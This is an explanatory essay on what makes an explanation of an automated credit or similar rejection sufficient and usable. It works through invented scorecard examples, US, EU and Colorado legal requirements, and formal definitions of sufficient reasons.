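# What counts as a sufficient and usable explanation of an automated rejection

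## What can a rejected applicant be told?

An adverse decision denies a person something they sought, such as a loan, a job, an insurance policy or a welfare benefit. Computer models now make many of these decisions, or supply the number that settles them, and the rejected person usually wants to know why. An explanation can be accurate but omit most of what decided the case, or complete but useless to someone who has to act on it. Computer scientists, lawyers and psychologists have proposed several standards for judging explanations, and these standards sometimes conflict.

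Many of the examples come from consumer credit. US law requires a lender that refuses credit to state its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes how lenders have long scored applicants with simple formulas and have recently moved to more complex machine-learning models.

### From features to a decision

A scoring model is a formula that turns information about an applicant into a single number, the score. Each piece of information the model uses, such as income or the number of months since the last missed payment, is called a feature. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's consumer page *What is a credit score?* defines a credit score as a prediction of credit behavior, such as how likely a person is to repay a loan on time.

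The simplest scoring model is a points table, or scorecard. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for its bank examiners (the text dates from 2007), explains how lenders build one. The modeler starts with a sample of past cases, normally at least 1,000 accounts that went well, 1,000 that went badly and about 750 rejected applicants. Statistical analysis then narrows the candidate characteristics, which may number in the hundreds, to a much smaller group that best separates good accounts from bad ones. Each possible answer on each remaining characteristic is worth a number of points, and the score is their total. Nobody knows whether the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the modeler has to make assumptions, and the finished model's scores for similar applicants depend partly on them.

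A lender turns scores into decisions by choosing a cut-off, the threshold between approval and refusal. The FDIC manual treats this as a business choice, because a looser cut-off brings in more customers but also more losses. Some lenders instead set a band of scores and have a person review the applications that fall inside it. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) also allows for such combinations, defining a credit scoring system as one that evaluates applicants mechanically from key attributes, alone or together with an evaluation of additional information. When a person's judgement has contributed to a decision, an explanation of the model alone covers only part of it.

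More elaborate models calculate the score differently but usually still compare it with a cutoff. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) presents a model whose points are learned from data. One of its features is a risk estimate from an outside source, where a higher number means lower risk. An applicant with an estimate of 33 falls below four thresholds (64, 71, 76 and 81) and gets points for each: 0.782, 0.748, 0.595 and 0.768. After a fixed deduction of 1.094, that leaves 1.799 points. The model scores the other features the same way and sorts the features into ten groups. It then converts each group's points into a probability of default with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−x)) and combines the ten probabilities into one. A lender would still have to choose the probability above which it rejects an applicant.

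That outside estimate is a summary of other risk markers, so an applicant who is told it was too low learns mainly that someone else's calculation was also unfavorable.

### A lender small enough to check by hand

Real scorecards are long and often secret, so the worked examples here use an invented lender with four yes-or-no features. It gives penalty points, so a high score is bad. (FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, run the other way, from 300 to 850, with high scores meaning low risk.)

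| Feature | Applies when the applicant has | Points | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a recent default | 5 | no | yes |
| B | cards more than 70% used | 3 | yes | yes |
| C | a credit history under two years | 2 | yes | yes |
| D | an income under $30,000 | 2 | yes | no |
| **Total** | | | **7** | **10** |

The score is 5A + 3B + 2C + 2D, where each letter is 1 if it applies and 0 if it does not. The lender rejects applicants who score 5 points or more, so it rejects both Dana and Omar.

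Thresholds affect the decision in two ways. Feature B records only whether an applicant has used more than 70% of the card limit, so an applicant at 71% receives the same penalty as one at 99%, and an applicant at 70% receives none. There is also a cut-off on the total. If the lender raised it from 5 to 8, Dana would qualify without any change in her features, but Omar still would not. An explanation that lists only Dana's features omits the effect of the cut-off.

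The lender also has records of 1,000 past applicants. Of these, 80 have A, 60 have both B and C, and 90 have both B and D. The lender refused everyone in these groups, because A alone, B with C, and B with D each reach 5 points. The groups can overlap, so their sizes may not add up to the number of refusals.

### Four explanations of one refusal

Suppose the lender writes to Dana. It could send her any of these sentences, and all of them would be true:

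- Important factors: "Your card balances counted most against you, followed by your short credit history and your low income."
- A sufficient reason: "We refuse everyone who has used more than 70% of their card limits and has a credit history under two years, whatever the rest of the application looks like."
- A counterfactual: "If you had used 70% of your card limits or less, we would have approved the loan."
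- Similar past cases: "We also refused an earlier applicant with nearly full cards, a credit history of fourteen months and an income of $27,000."

Dana cannot tell from the ranking of factors how the points combine. Removing the card penalty alone would bring her to 4 points and an approval, while removing either of the other two penalties alone would leave her at 5 and still refused. A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's feature values that guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. The one in the letter, B and C, omits her income, even though B and D would also have been sufficient. The counterfactual gives the one change that is enough but omits the 4 points that would remain. With the similar case, Dana has to guess which similarities mattered.

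Researchers have produced versions of all of these. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018) explained fictional refusals and other unwelcome decisions in four styles, none of which is a sufficient reason. The "input influence" style corresponds to the list of factors. The "sensitivity" style shows how far each input would have to move to change the outcome, so it is a set of one-feature counterfactuals. The other two are a case-based style and a "demographic" style, which reports outcome statistics for people of the same age, gender, income level or occupation.

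Chen and colleagues come closer to a guarantee. For an applicant whom their model rates as high risk, they report that the model also predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data who had an outside risk estimate of 63 or less and revolving balances of at least 73% of their credit limit. They found no exception among those records, but a future applicant might be the first.

One of their lists of an applicant's four most important factors contains only three distinct features, because the average age of the applicant's accounts appears twice, as "48 months or less" and again as "69 months or less". One of their tables shows the five past cases most similar to an applicant whom the model rates as bad, and one of those five people had kept up the payments. An explanation based on similar cases can give either what the model predicted or what the people went on to do, and what they did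 sometimes casts doubt on the decision it is supposed to explain. Binns and colleagues used actual outcomes. In their example, a driver named Sarah, who did not get the cheapest insurance rate, is told about Claire, a comparable customer who had an accident the following year.

Which sentence Dana should get depends on what she wants it for. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, distinguish three aims. An explanation may help her understand why the lender refused her, change a future decision by showing what would have to be different when she next applies, or contest the past decision by demanding that the lender revoke it because it was wrong. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish the second aim, recourse, from the third. Recourse is a person's ability to obtain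 a favorable decision later through actions open to them, while contesting concerns the decision already made.

### "Why this and not that?"

People who ask why P happened usually want to know why P happened rather than Q. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), a review of work on explanation from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, presents this as one of its main findings. Miller follows the philosopher Peter Lipton in calling P the fact and Q the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, so the listener has to infer it.

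Foils come in different sorts. The philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber, whose scheme Miller reports, distinguish contrasts between two outcomes, between two people and between two times. Each of these gives Dana a different question:

- Why did the lender refuse me rather than approve me?
- Why did it refuse me when it approved my colleague?
- Why did it refuse me this year when it approved me last year?

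The answer to the second question depends on who the colleague is. If the colleague has a short credit history and a low income (4 points, approved), the difference is Dana's card use. If the colleague has nearly full cards and no other penalty (3 points, approved), the difference is Dana's credit history and income. Both answers are correct, yet they have no feature in common. An explanation's reference is the case or typical profile with which it compares the applicant, and changing the reference can change the whole explanation.

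If the points and cut-off have not changed, Dana's card use must have gone up since the lender approved her last year. Her credit history was even shorter then, so C already applied. B and C together make 5 points, so the lender could have approved her only if B did not apply.

An answer fails if it fits the foil as well as the fact. In Miller's example, "because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. Similarly, "your income is low" does not explain to Dana why the lender preferred a colleague whose income is also low.

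Lipton argued that contrastive questions are generally easier to answer than plain ones, since the explainer needs only the difference between the two cases and can ignore everything they share. But a lender writes to thousands of people and does not know each person's foil, the case they are comparing theirs with. The obvious default, "why refused rather than approved?", does little to narrow the answer because it has the form "why P rather than not-P?". Lipton warned, as Miller notes, that a question of this form amounts to asking for all the causes of P. The lender therefore has to narrow the answer mostly by choosing a particular approved case to compare with, which may be a real applicant, Dana's own past or, in a counterfactual, a slightly altered version of Dana.

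Some researchers dispute how general the pattern is. Van Bouwel and Weber hold that some why-questions have no foil at all, typically those asked out of curiosity. Miller also finds that people rarely expect a complete list of causes and instead pick out one or two, which would favor short explanations. But most of this evidence concerns how people explain ordinary events and behavior to one another, so it is a good source of hypotheses about refusal letters but weaker support for conclusions about them.

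### The HELOC data

Many experiments on explaining refusals use the same dataset, which researchers call HELOC. The credit-scoring company FICO released it in 2018 for a public competition called the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. It holds 10,459 anonymized applications for home equity lines of credit, which are loans that use the borrower's home as collateral. Each application has 23 features, all from credit-bureau files. The applicants wanted credit lines of $5,000 to $150,000, according to *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020). One feature, revolving balances as a share of the credit limit, is close to the invented lender's B, and several measure the length of the credit history, as C does. The outcome to predict is whether the person fell 90 days or more behind on payments within 24 months of opening the account.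 Work on recourse such as *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) relies on the data, and papers still cite it, including *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026).

HELOC records whether borrowers repaid, so it contains no rejections to explain. Of the dataset's peculiarities, this one most affects what the experiments can establish. Researchers have to create the rejections, and most do so by training a model on the repayment outcome and treating a prediction of "bad" as a rejection. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) instead used two hand-written approval rules to generate both the rejections and their explanations.

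The people in the dataset are also unusual. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) reports that 52.2% of them have the bad outcome, and Chen and colleagues infer that somebody had already selected the group for risk of default, using a rule that FICO did not publish. A condition that applies to 7% of these applicants might apply to a far smaller share of an ordinary lender's applicants.

Missing values are coded as −7, −8 and −9, and careless methods treat these codes as quantities. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (2019) handles them separately from ordinary numbers, but still prints a counterfactual in which the months since the last delinquency are "−9 rather than 15". Someone would have to translate that before an applicant could use it.

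Finally, the outcome is hard to predict. Chen and colleagues compared their model with many alternatives, including neural networks and boosted trees, and the best accuracy on unseen cases was 73.8%, which means about one prediction in four was wrong. An explanation of a HELOC "refusal" can therefore describe the model perfectly even when the person would have paid on time.

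## What must the decision-maker say by law?

US credit law entitles Dana to the lender's main reasons for rejecting her. European Union law entitles people to information about how an automated system used their data. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 covers credit, jobs, housing and public benefits. None of the laws compared here gives Dana a general right to a sufficient reason or requires the lender to name something she can change.

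| Law | Must the stated reasons guarantee the rejection? | Must the explanation be short? | Must the person be able to act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | Only in automatic denials | No, but the official commentary advises against more than four reasons | No |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation | No | Yes, "concise" | No, though a statement of how different data would have changed the result can be enough |
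| EU AI Act, Article 86 | No | No | No |
| Colorado Senate Bill 26-189 | No | No, but it must be in plain language | No, but the notice must explain how to seek a correction or a human review |

### Principal reasons in US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) mainly prohibits discrimination by lenders. In 1976, Congress added a duty to explain, which applies when a lender refuses an application, closes an account, refuses to raise a credit limit or worsens the terms of an existing account.

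A lender can state its reasons in the refusal itself or tell the applicant that she may ask for them. She then has 60 days to ask, and the lender has 30 days to answer, according to the Act's text on govinfo.gov. Either way, the statement of reasons is valid only if it contains "the specific reasons for the adverse action taken".

Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds that these must be the principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation, and its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) quotes the rule that a lender may not tell an applicant only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. So Dana's lender could not tell her only that she has 7 points and that it refuses everyone with 5 or more. That would be true, but she would not learn which features produced the points.

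Most of the detail is in the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*. It sets no number of reasons, but states that more than four are "not likely to be helpful to the applicant". It offers no evidence for that figure, and a lender that lists five reasons has not broken a rule.

The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. This applies even if the applicant can't see what the factor has to do with repaying a loan, as with the commentary's example, "age of automobile".

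But under the commentary, a creditor "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Dana's lender could therefore write only "income" and "length of credit history". She would probably guess that more income is better, but she would not learn that the thresholds are $30,000 and two years, or that the two penalties together are too small to cause a refusal.

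When a scoring model and a loan officer both judge an application, the lender must give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If the model refused her, the reasons are factors from the model. If she passed the model but the officer refused her, they are factors from the officer's review, even if the model had scored the same factors. If a middling score sent her application to an officer who refused it, the lender must give reasons from both stages, and the remark about four reasons applies to the combined list.

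The required reason does guarantee the rejection in one situation. Some lenders automatically deny an application because of a single fact, such as a bankruptcy or the applicant being a minor, and the commentary requires them to disclose that specific fact. Since these lenders refuse everyone to whom the fact applies, it is a sufficient reason with only one feature. The requirement follows from how these lenders decide, though, and nothing comparable applies when several penalties add up to a refusal.

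A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, often applies to the same letter. If the lender used a credit score in refusing, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent inquiries about the applicant's credit was one of them. These factors explain the score, which may come from an outside company, while the reasons ECOA requires must explain the lender's decision. The commentary treats the duties as separate, so a lender cannot satisfy ECOA by passing on the factors behind the score. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also has notice rules for employers, landlords and insurers who act on a consumer report.

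### Choosing Dana's reasons

A lender with a scorecard has to decide which of an applicant's features were the principal ones. The commentary describes two acceptable methods, and both compare the applicant's points on each feature with an average:

- Compare with applicants who only just passed, meaning those whose total was at or slightly above the minimum passing score.
- Compare with all applicants.

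The lender then reports the features on which the applicant did worst relative to that average. It may also use any other method that produces substantially similar results to either one.

The invented lender gives penalty points, so "worst" here means furthest above the average rather than below it. Suppose its borderline approved applicants average 2.4 points on B (nearly full cards), 0.4 on C (a short credit history) and 0.4 on D (a low income), while all applicants average 1.0, 1.2 and 0.6. Dana has no recent default, so A cannot count against her under either method.

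| Feature | Dana's points | Borderline approved average | Dana's excess | All applicants' average | Dana's excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, nearly full cards | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | **2.0** |
| C, short credit history | 2 | 0.4 | **1.6** | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| D, low income | 2 | 0.4 | **1.6** | 0.6 | **1.4** |

If the lender reports two reasons, it would list her credit history and income under the first method, and her card balances and income under the second. Both letters would follow a method that is acceptable under the commentary.

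The two reasons in the first letter, C and D, do not guarantee a rejection, because together they make only 4 points and the lender refuses at 5. An approved applicant with 3 or 4 points has either nearly full cards and nothing else (3 points) or a short history and a low income (4 points). The averages of 2.4, 0.4 and 0.4 are possible only if four-fifths of the borderline group are of the first kind and one-fifth are of the second. So one in five of the people the lender compared Dana with got a loan despite having both of the features that her letter gives as reasons for refusing her.

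The first letter also leaves out her card balances (B), the only feature whose penalty she could remove on its own to get approved. B doesn't stand out in this comparison because most borderline applicants have that penalty too. They were approved because they had no other penalty, but the method considers each feature separately and doesn't account for how the points combine.

The second letter does better, but only by luck. It names B and D, which together make 5 points and guarantee the rejection, but the method never adds up the points of the features it selects or checks them against the cut-off. Suppose that three-quarters of all applicants had nearly full cards and the other averages stayed the same. B would then average 2.25 points, Dana's excess over that average would fall to 0.75, and the second method would also report C and D, even though her features, the points and the cut-off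 had not changed.

A is the first reason for Omar's rejection under both methods, and A alone guarantees that he is rejected. He has a recent default, and the lender never approves anyone with one, so the borderline average on A is zero and his excess is the full 5 points. If the pool of all applicants is the 1,000 past applicants, 80 of whom have a default, the average is 0.4 and his excess is 4.6. The methods differ only on his second reason, which is his credit history under the first and his card balances under the second.

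The disagreement would disappear from Dana's letter if the lender listed all three of her penalized features, which would still be within the suggested four. That is easy when the whole scorecard has four features. The HELOC data has 23, so a list of four could leave out a good deal, and what it leaves out could depend on the method. I don't read the commentary as treating this as a defect. Its two methods identify where an applicant compares badly, which can reasonably be called a principal reason but is different from what made the rejection certain.

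### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

A scorecard gives each feature points that a lender can compare, but more complex models may have no separate number for each feature. The CFPB issued two circulars on what lenders must say when they use these models.

In the first, Circular 2022-03 (May 2022), the CFPB said that the duty to give specific reasons applies whatever the technology, so a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving accurate reasons. A lender's failure to understand its own model was no defense. In a footnote, the CFPB addressed a common workaround, running a separate explanation method on a finished model. Such methods only approximate the model, and the CFPB expected lenders to be able to check that the approximation was accurate, which it warned might be impossible for some models.

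The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), was about vagueness. The regulation comes with sample forms that contain a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders might be tempted to tick the nearest one. The circular gave examples of what would probably fail:

- A model refuses someone because of their profession, and the lender writes "insufficient projected income".
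- A lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy, and writes "purchasing history". It would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the type of goods.

Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, when the bureau also withdrew dozens of other documents. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau's statement that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" and that the review of its guidance will continue.

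The practical effect is limited. The 2023 circular described such documents as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties. The duties they interpreted come from the Act, the regulation and the commentary, which still require specific reasons that accurately describe the factors used. The commentary on the sample forms also still rules out ticking the closest available reason. It gives the example of a lender that considers only references from banks, which should write "insufficient bank references" and not "insufficient credit references".

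Lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's explicit guidance on how these rules apply to complex models. A lender that refused someone based on profession could now argue that "insufficient projected income" is a specific enough reason, and there would be no federal guidance directly against it. The argument still looks weak, because the model used profession, and income was only the lender's theory of why profession mattered.

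Two rules changed Regulation B in 2026, but the CFPB's summary of them mentions no change to the letter that a rejected applicant receives. According to the bureau's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, a final rule of April 22 removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying and restricted credit programs designed for particular groups. The rule took effect on July 21, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. The second rule, of May 1, cut back the data that lenders must collect on small-business loans, including data on the reasons for denials. Those data go into a government collection that is separate from the applicant's letter.

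The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the April rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their suit challenges the same three changes, so its outcome should not directly affect what a refusal letter must contain.

The Act's notice rules have purposes beyond naming factors. The 2022 circular cites a 1976 Senate report, according to which applicants would use the reasons to improve their credit status or correct a lender's mistake. These purposes are close to what the previous section called recourse and contesting, but Congress did not make either one a test of the explanation. A lender that refuses someone because of a feature they cannot change must still name that feature, and naming it is enough to comply.

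### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to the use of personal data, so it covers many kinds of decision, not only credit. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorized by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

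Article 15 also gives a person the right to ask whether such automated decision-making took place and to obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making. For years lawyers disagreed about whether this required an explanation of the individual decision or only a general description of the system.

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled that question on February 27, 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). As SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts, an Austrian mobile operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth ten euros a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given CK meaningful information about the logic involved, and the Court of Justice had to decide what such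 information consists of.

The credit agency owed the explanation even though the phone company made the refusal. The Court had already held in *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), in December 2023, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. Without that rule, an applicant could be left with no explanation, because the company that refused them may not know the reasons behind the score.

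In the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment the Court held that the person is entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the particular result. They must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step of the computation meets that standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

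The Court also suggested that, for a credit profile like CK's, the national court could find an explanation sufficiently transparent and intelligible if it told the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or close to one. The Court offered it as one form that could be adequate, so a company may choose another.

If Dana's lender were in the EU and decided by computer alone, it could satisfy most of this in two sentences: "We give 5 points for a recent default, 3 for using more than 70% of your card limits, 2 for a credit history under two years and 2 for an income under $30,000. We refuse at 5 points, and you had 7." From this Dana could work out every sufficient reason and every change that would have helped, but only because the formula is tiny. A lender whose formula has hundreds of interacting features has to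 leave out most of the calculation to be concise, and the judgment does not require that what remains guarantee the result.

A statement about changed data also leaves the lender a choice. Dana would have been approved with lower card balances, or with both a longer credit history and a higher income. The judgment contains no rule for choosing between these. It also does not require a change that she could make, since the Court was concerned with whether she can understand the result. The Court emphasized enabling people to use their Article 22 rights, above all to express their point of view and contest the decision, rather than recourse.

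Companies often object that their scoring method is a trade secret. The Court did not accept that this automatically justifies refusing an explanation. The company must give the information it claims is protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see.

### Article 86 of the EU's AI Act

The GDPR rights described above apply only when a decision is solely automated or largely determined by a score. Article 86 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers some decisions in which people play a larger part. It applies when an organization bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" system on the Act's list. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list includes systems for judging creditworthiness, selecting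 job applicants, pricing life and health insurance, and determining eligibility for public benefits.

Such a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. These main elements resemble the principal reasons in US law, and the article likewise doesn't specify how to choose them. It doesn't limit the explanation's length, or require that the elements together guarantee the outcome or that the person can change them. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it may add little to the GDPR for fully automated refusals.

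The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the starting date for Article 86. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for the uses on this list. Article 86 is not in that chapter, but the rule that classifies a system as high-risk is. If that rule is postponed, the right could be formally in force without clearly applying to any system. The starting date in practice therefore also depends on the amending legislation.

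### Colorado's law from 2027

Colorado passed a broad law on automated decisions in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken full effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services, though it treats most insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules on algorithms.

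The law covers even partly automated decisions, as long as the system's output "materially influences" them, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a loan officer takes seriously would normally count, even if the officer makes the final decision.

Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the organization must send a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data used. If the person asks, the organization must provide instructions for correcting inaccurate data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", a human review.

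Under the statute, the reviewer must have the authority to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and may not simply default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output. The statute does not entitle the rejected person to equivalent information. Their notice must cover the system's role and the kinds of data it used. On the statute alone, the reviewer of Dana's case could therefore know more than Dana about why she was refused.

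The legislature left the details of the notice to the state's attorney general, whose draft rules of August 2026 narrowed this gap. They would have required the notice to give the principal reasons for the outcome "with specificity", according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). The law firm concluded that employers will not be able to use a vendor's tool for employment decisions in Colorado if the vendor cannot produce the principal reasons behind an individual output. The draft would also have required disclosure of the personal data, inferences, scores or missing information that led to the decision, as MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* describes. Requiring disclosure of missing information is unusual, and it would help someone whose application failed because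 a record was absent.

The state has since adopted its rules. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reported on December 2 that they expressly cover loan servicing and debt collection and set out when a company can decline a request for human review. The adopted wording on reasons may differ from the August draft, because the Colorado Attorney General scheduled a revised draft for September and accepted comments until at least October 26, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page.

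A creditor that sends the federal notice required by ECOA does not have to send a separate Colorado notice if the federal one also meets Colorado's requirements. A bare list of reasons such as "income; length of credit history" would not meet them, because it leaves out the role of the scoring system and the applicant's rights to correction and review. The creditor can add those to the same letter.

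Correction is the only specific step Colorado gives a rejected applicant. The right covers personal data that is factually wrong or materially inaccurate, but not opinions, predictions or scores. If the lender recorded Dana's income as $27,000 when it was $37,000, she could have the figure corrected and ask for the decision to be reconsidered, and with 5 points she would still be over the line. The right does not help her if she thinks 3 points is too harsh a penalty for nearly full cards. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, and the law creates no new right for individuals to sue.

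## When does a stated condition guarantee the rejection?

US law lets Dana's lender send either of the two letters, but only the one naming her card balances and her income (B and D) gives reasons that guarantee a rejection. Computer scientists have formally defined such reasons.

Write f(x) for the decision on applicant x, and let Z be the domain of the guarantee, meaning the set of cases over which the lender claims it. A set S of x's feature values is a sufficient reason if every case in Z that shares those values gets the same decision. In symbols:

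For every z in Z: if z agrees with x on S, then f(z) = f(x).

An applicant's complete list of features always passes this test, because only an identical application matches it. Most of the research is therefore about finding smaller sets that also pass.

### Where the definition came from

The modern version of a sufficient reason goes back to *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018). They worked with models that compute the probability of an outcome from the features and compare it with a threshold. They called a sufficient reason a "PI-explanation", after the prime implicant, which in logic is a condition that guarantees an outcome and has no unnecessary parts.

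In the running example, a model decides university admissions using four facts: work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam result and school grades. One applicant has work experience and is applying for the first time, but he failed the exam and has poor grades. The model rejects him, and the only PI-explanation is the failed exam together with the poor grades. A second applicant has good grades, but she has no work experience, has applied before and failed the exam. Her rejection has two PI-explanations: no work experience together with the failed exam, and no work experience together with the earlier application.

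*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) extended the idea to any model that can be written as constraints for a logic or optimization solver, and demonstrated it on neural networks. Abduction is reasoning from an outcome back to assumptions that would entail it, and "abductive explanation" is still a common name for the result.

The term "sufficient reason" comes from *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020), where a sufficient reason is minimal by definition. Other researchers treat minimality as a separate requirement, which is more convenient here because there are two kinds of minimality.

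### Dana's sufficient reasons

With a points table, anyone can check a proposed reason by hand. They keep the penalties that the reason names, set every other feature to the value most favorable to the applicant, and see whether the total still reaches 5.

| Features held fixed | Lowest possible score | Rejection certain? |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | 5 | Yes |
| B and D | 5 | Yes |
| C and D | 4 | No |
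| B alone | 3 | No |

Neither of Dana's sufficient reasons includes her lack of a recent default (A). A default could only have added points, so each reason guarantees the rejection with or without one.

Darwiche and Hirth combine all the sufficient reasons for a decision into its "complete reason". They call a feature necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and prove that changing only that feature always changes the decision. Dana's complete reason is "B, and also C or D". Nearly full cards (B) are part of both her sufficient reasons, so that feature is necessary. Omar's complete reason is "A, or else B and C". He has no necessary feature, so the lender would still refuse him if any one of his penalties were removed.

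They also propose a strict rule for the word "because": a decision is made because of certain features only if those features are its only sufficient reason. Under that rule, the lender should not tell Dana that it refused her "because of" her cards and her short history, since her cards and her income would also have been enough. It could write an "even if" sentence instead: "We would have refused you even if your income had been $30,000 or more, because you have nearly full cards and a short credit history." This follows the rule, since with the higher income her cards and short history would be the only sufficient reason left. Dana would also learn that a raise alone would not have helped, which she might badly want to know.

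A decision can have many more than two sufficient reasons. Shih and colleagues trained a model to guess the party of members of the US House of Representatives from 16 votes. They found 30 sufficient reasons for the model's guess about one Republican, and the shortest included 9 of the 16 votes. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the number can grow exponentially, although a compact formula may still capture them all. A lender with a realistic model will usually have to choose one or two to send, and the definition contains no rule for choosing them.

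### Over which cases does the guarantee hold?

The strongest guarantee covers every combination of feature values that the model could receive. If Dana's letter says that B and C are sufficient for rejection across all these combinations, she can infer that changing anything else on her form would not have led to approval, and that the lender will refuse a friend with the same two features as long as the model stays the same. One approved applicant with both features would prove the letter false.

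This guarantee must hold for every combination of applicant details, including impossible ones such as a 19-year-old with a thirty-year credit history. Excluding impossible combinations can make the reasons shorter. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) studies guarantees restricted to feasible cases and shows that every minimal reason over all inputs contains a minimal reason over the feasible ones.

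Under the restriction to feasible applicants, a guarantee can depend on a factor the model doesn't use. Suppose the invented lender also asks whether an applicant is under 20 but gives no points for the answer, and counts only accounts in the applicant's own name, which nobody can open before turning 18. Every applicant under 20 then has a credit history under two years, so among feasible applicants, being under 20 and having nearly full cards guarantees a rejection. But a lender that gave age as a reason would be misdescribing its own model, and Regulation B requires the stated reasons to be factors that the lender actually considered or scored.

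Cooper and Amgoud call such explanations superfluous and reject any reason whose feasible cases are only some of those covered by another valid reason. Everyone under 20 with nearly full cards also has a short history, but some people with a short history and nearly full cards are 20 or older, so the reason that mentions age drops out and B with C remains. This fix makes the computation harder. It also depends on a correct list of impossible combinations, and a mistake in that list can break the guarantee.

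A third option is to give a weaker guarantee. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a local version, in which the features outside the reason may vary only within a set distance of the applicant's own values. Suppose Dana's cards are 95% used, her history is 14 months long and her income is $27,000. Card use may vary by up to 30 percentage points, history by 6 months and income by $5,000. If card use is fixed at 95%, every applicant within these ranges still has a history under two years and at least 5 points. Card use alone is therefore a sufficient reason under this weaker guarantee, although it is worth only 3 points.

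Dana can infer from the local guarantee that small improvements elsewhere would not have changed the result while her cards stayed that full. She can't infer that the lender refuses everyone whose cards are 95% used, because it approves people with nearly full cards and no other penalty. She also can't infer that she would still be rejected if she waited a year and earned $10,000 more. A letter that said only "your card use was sufficient for this decision" could lead her to make both mistakes. A local guarantee is therefore of little use to an applicant who doesn't know how large a change it covers.

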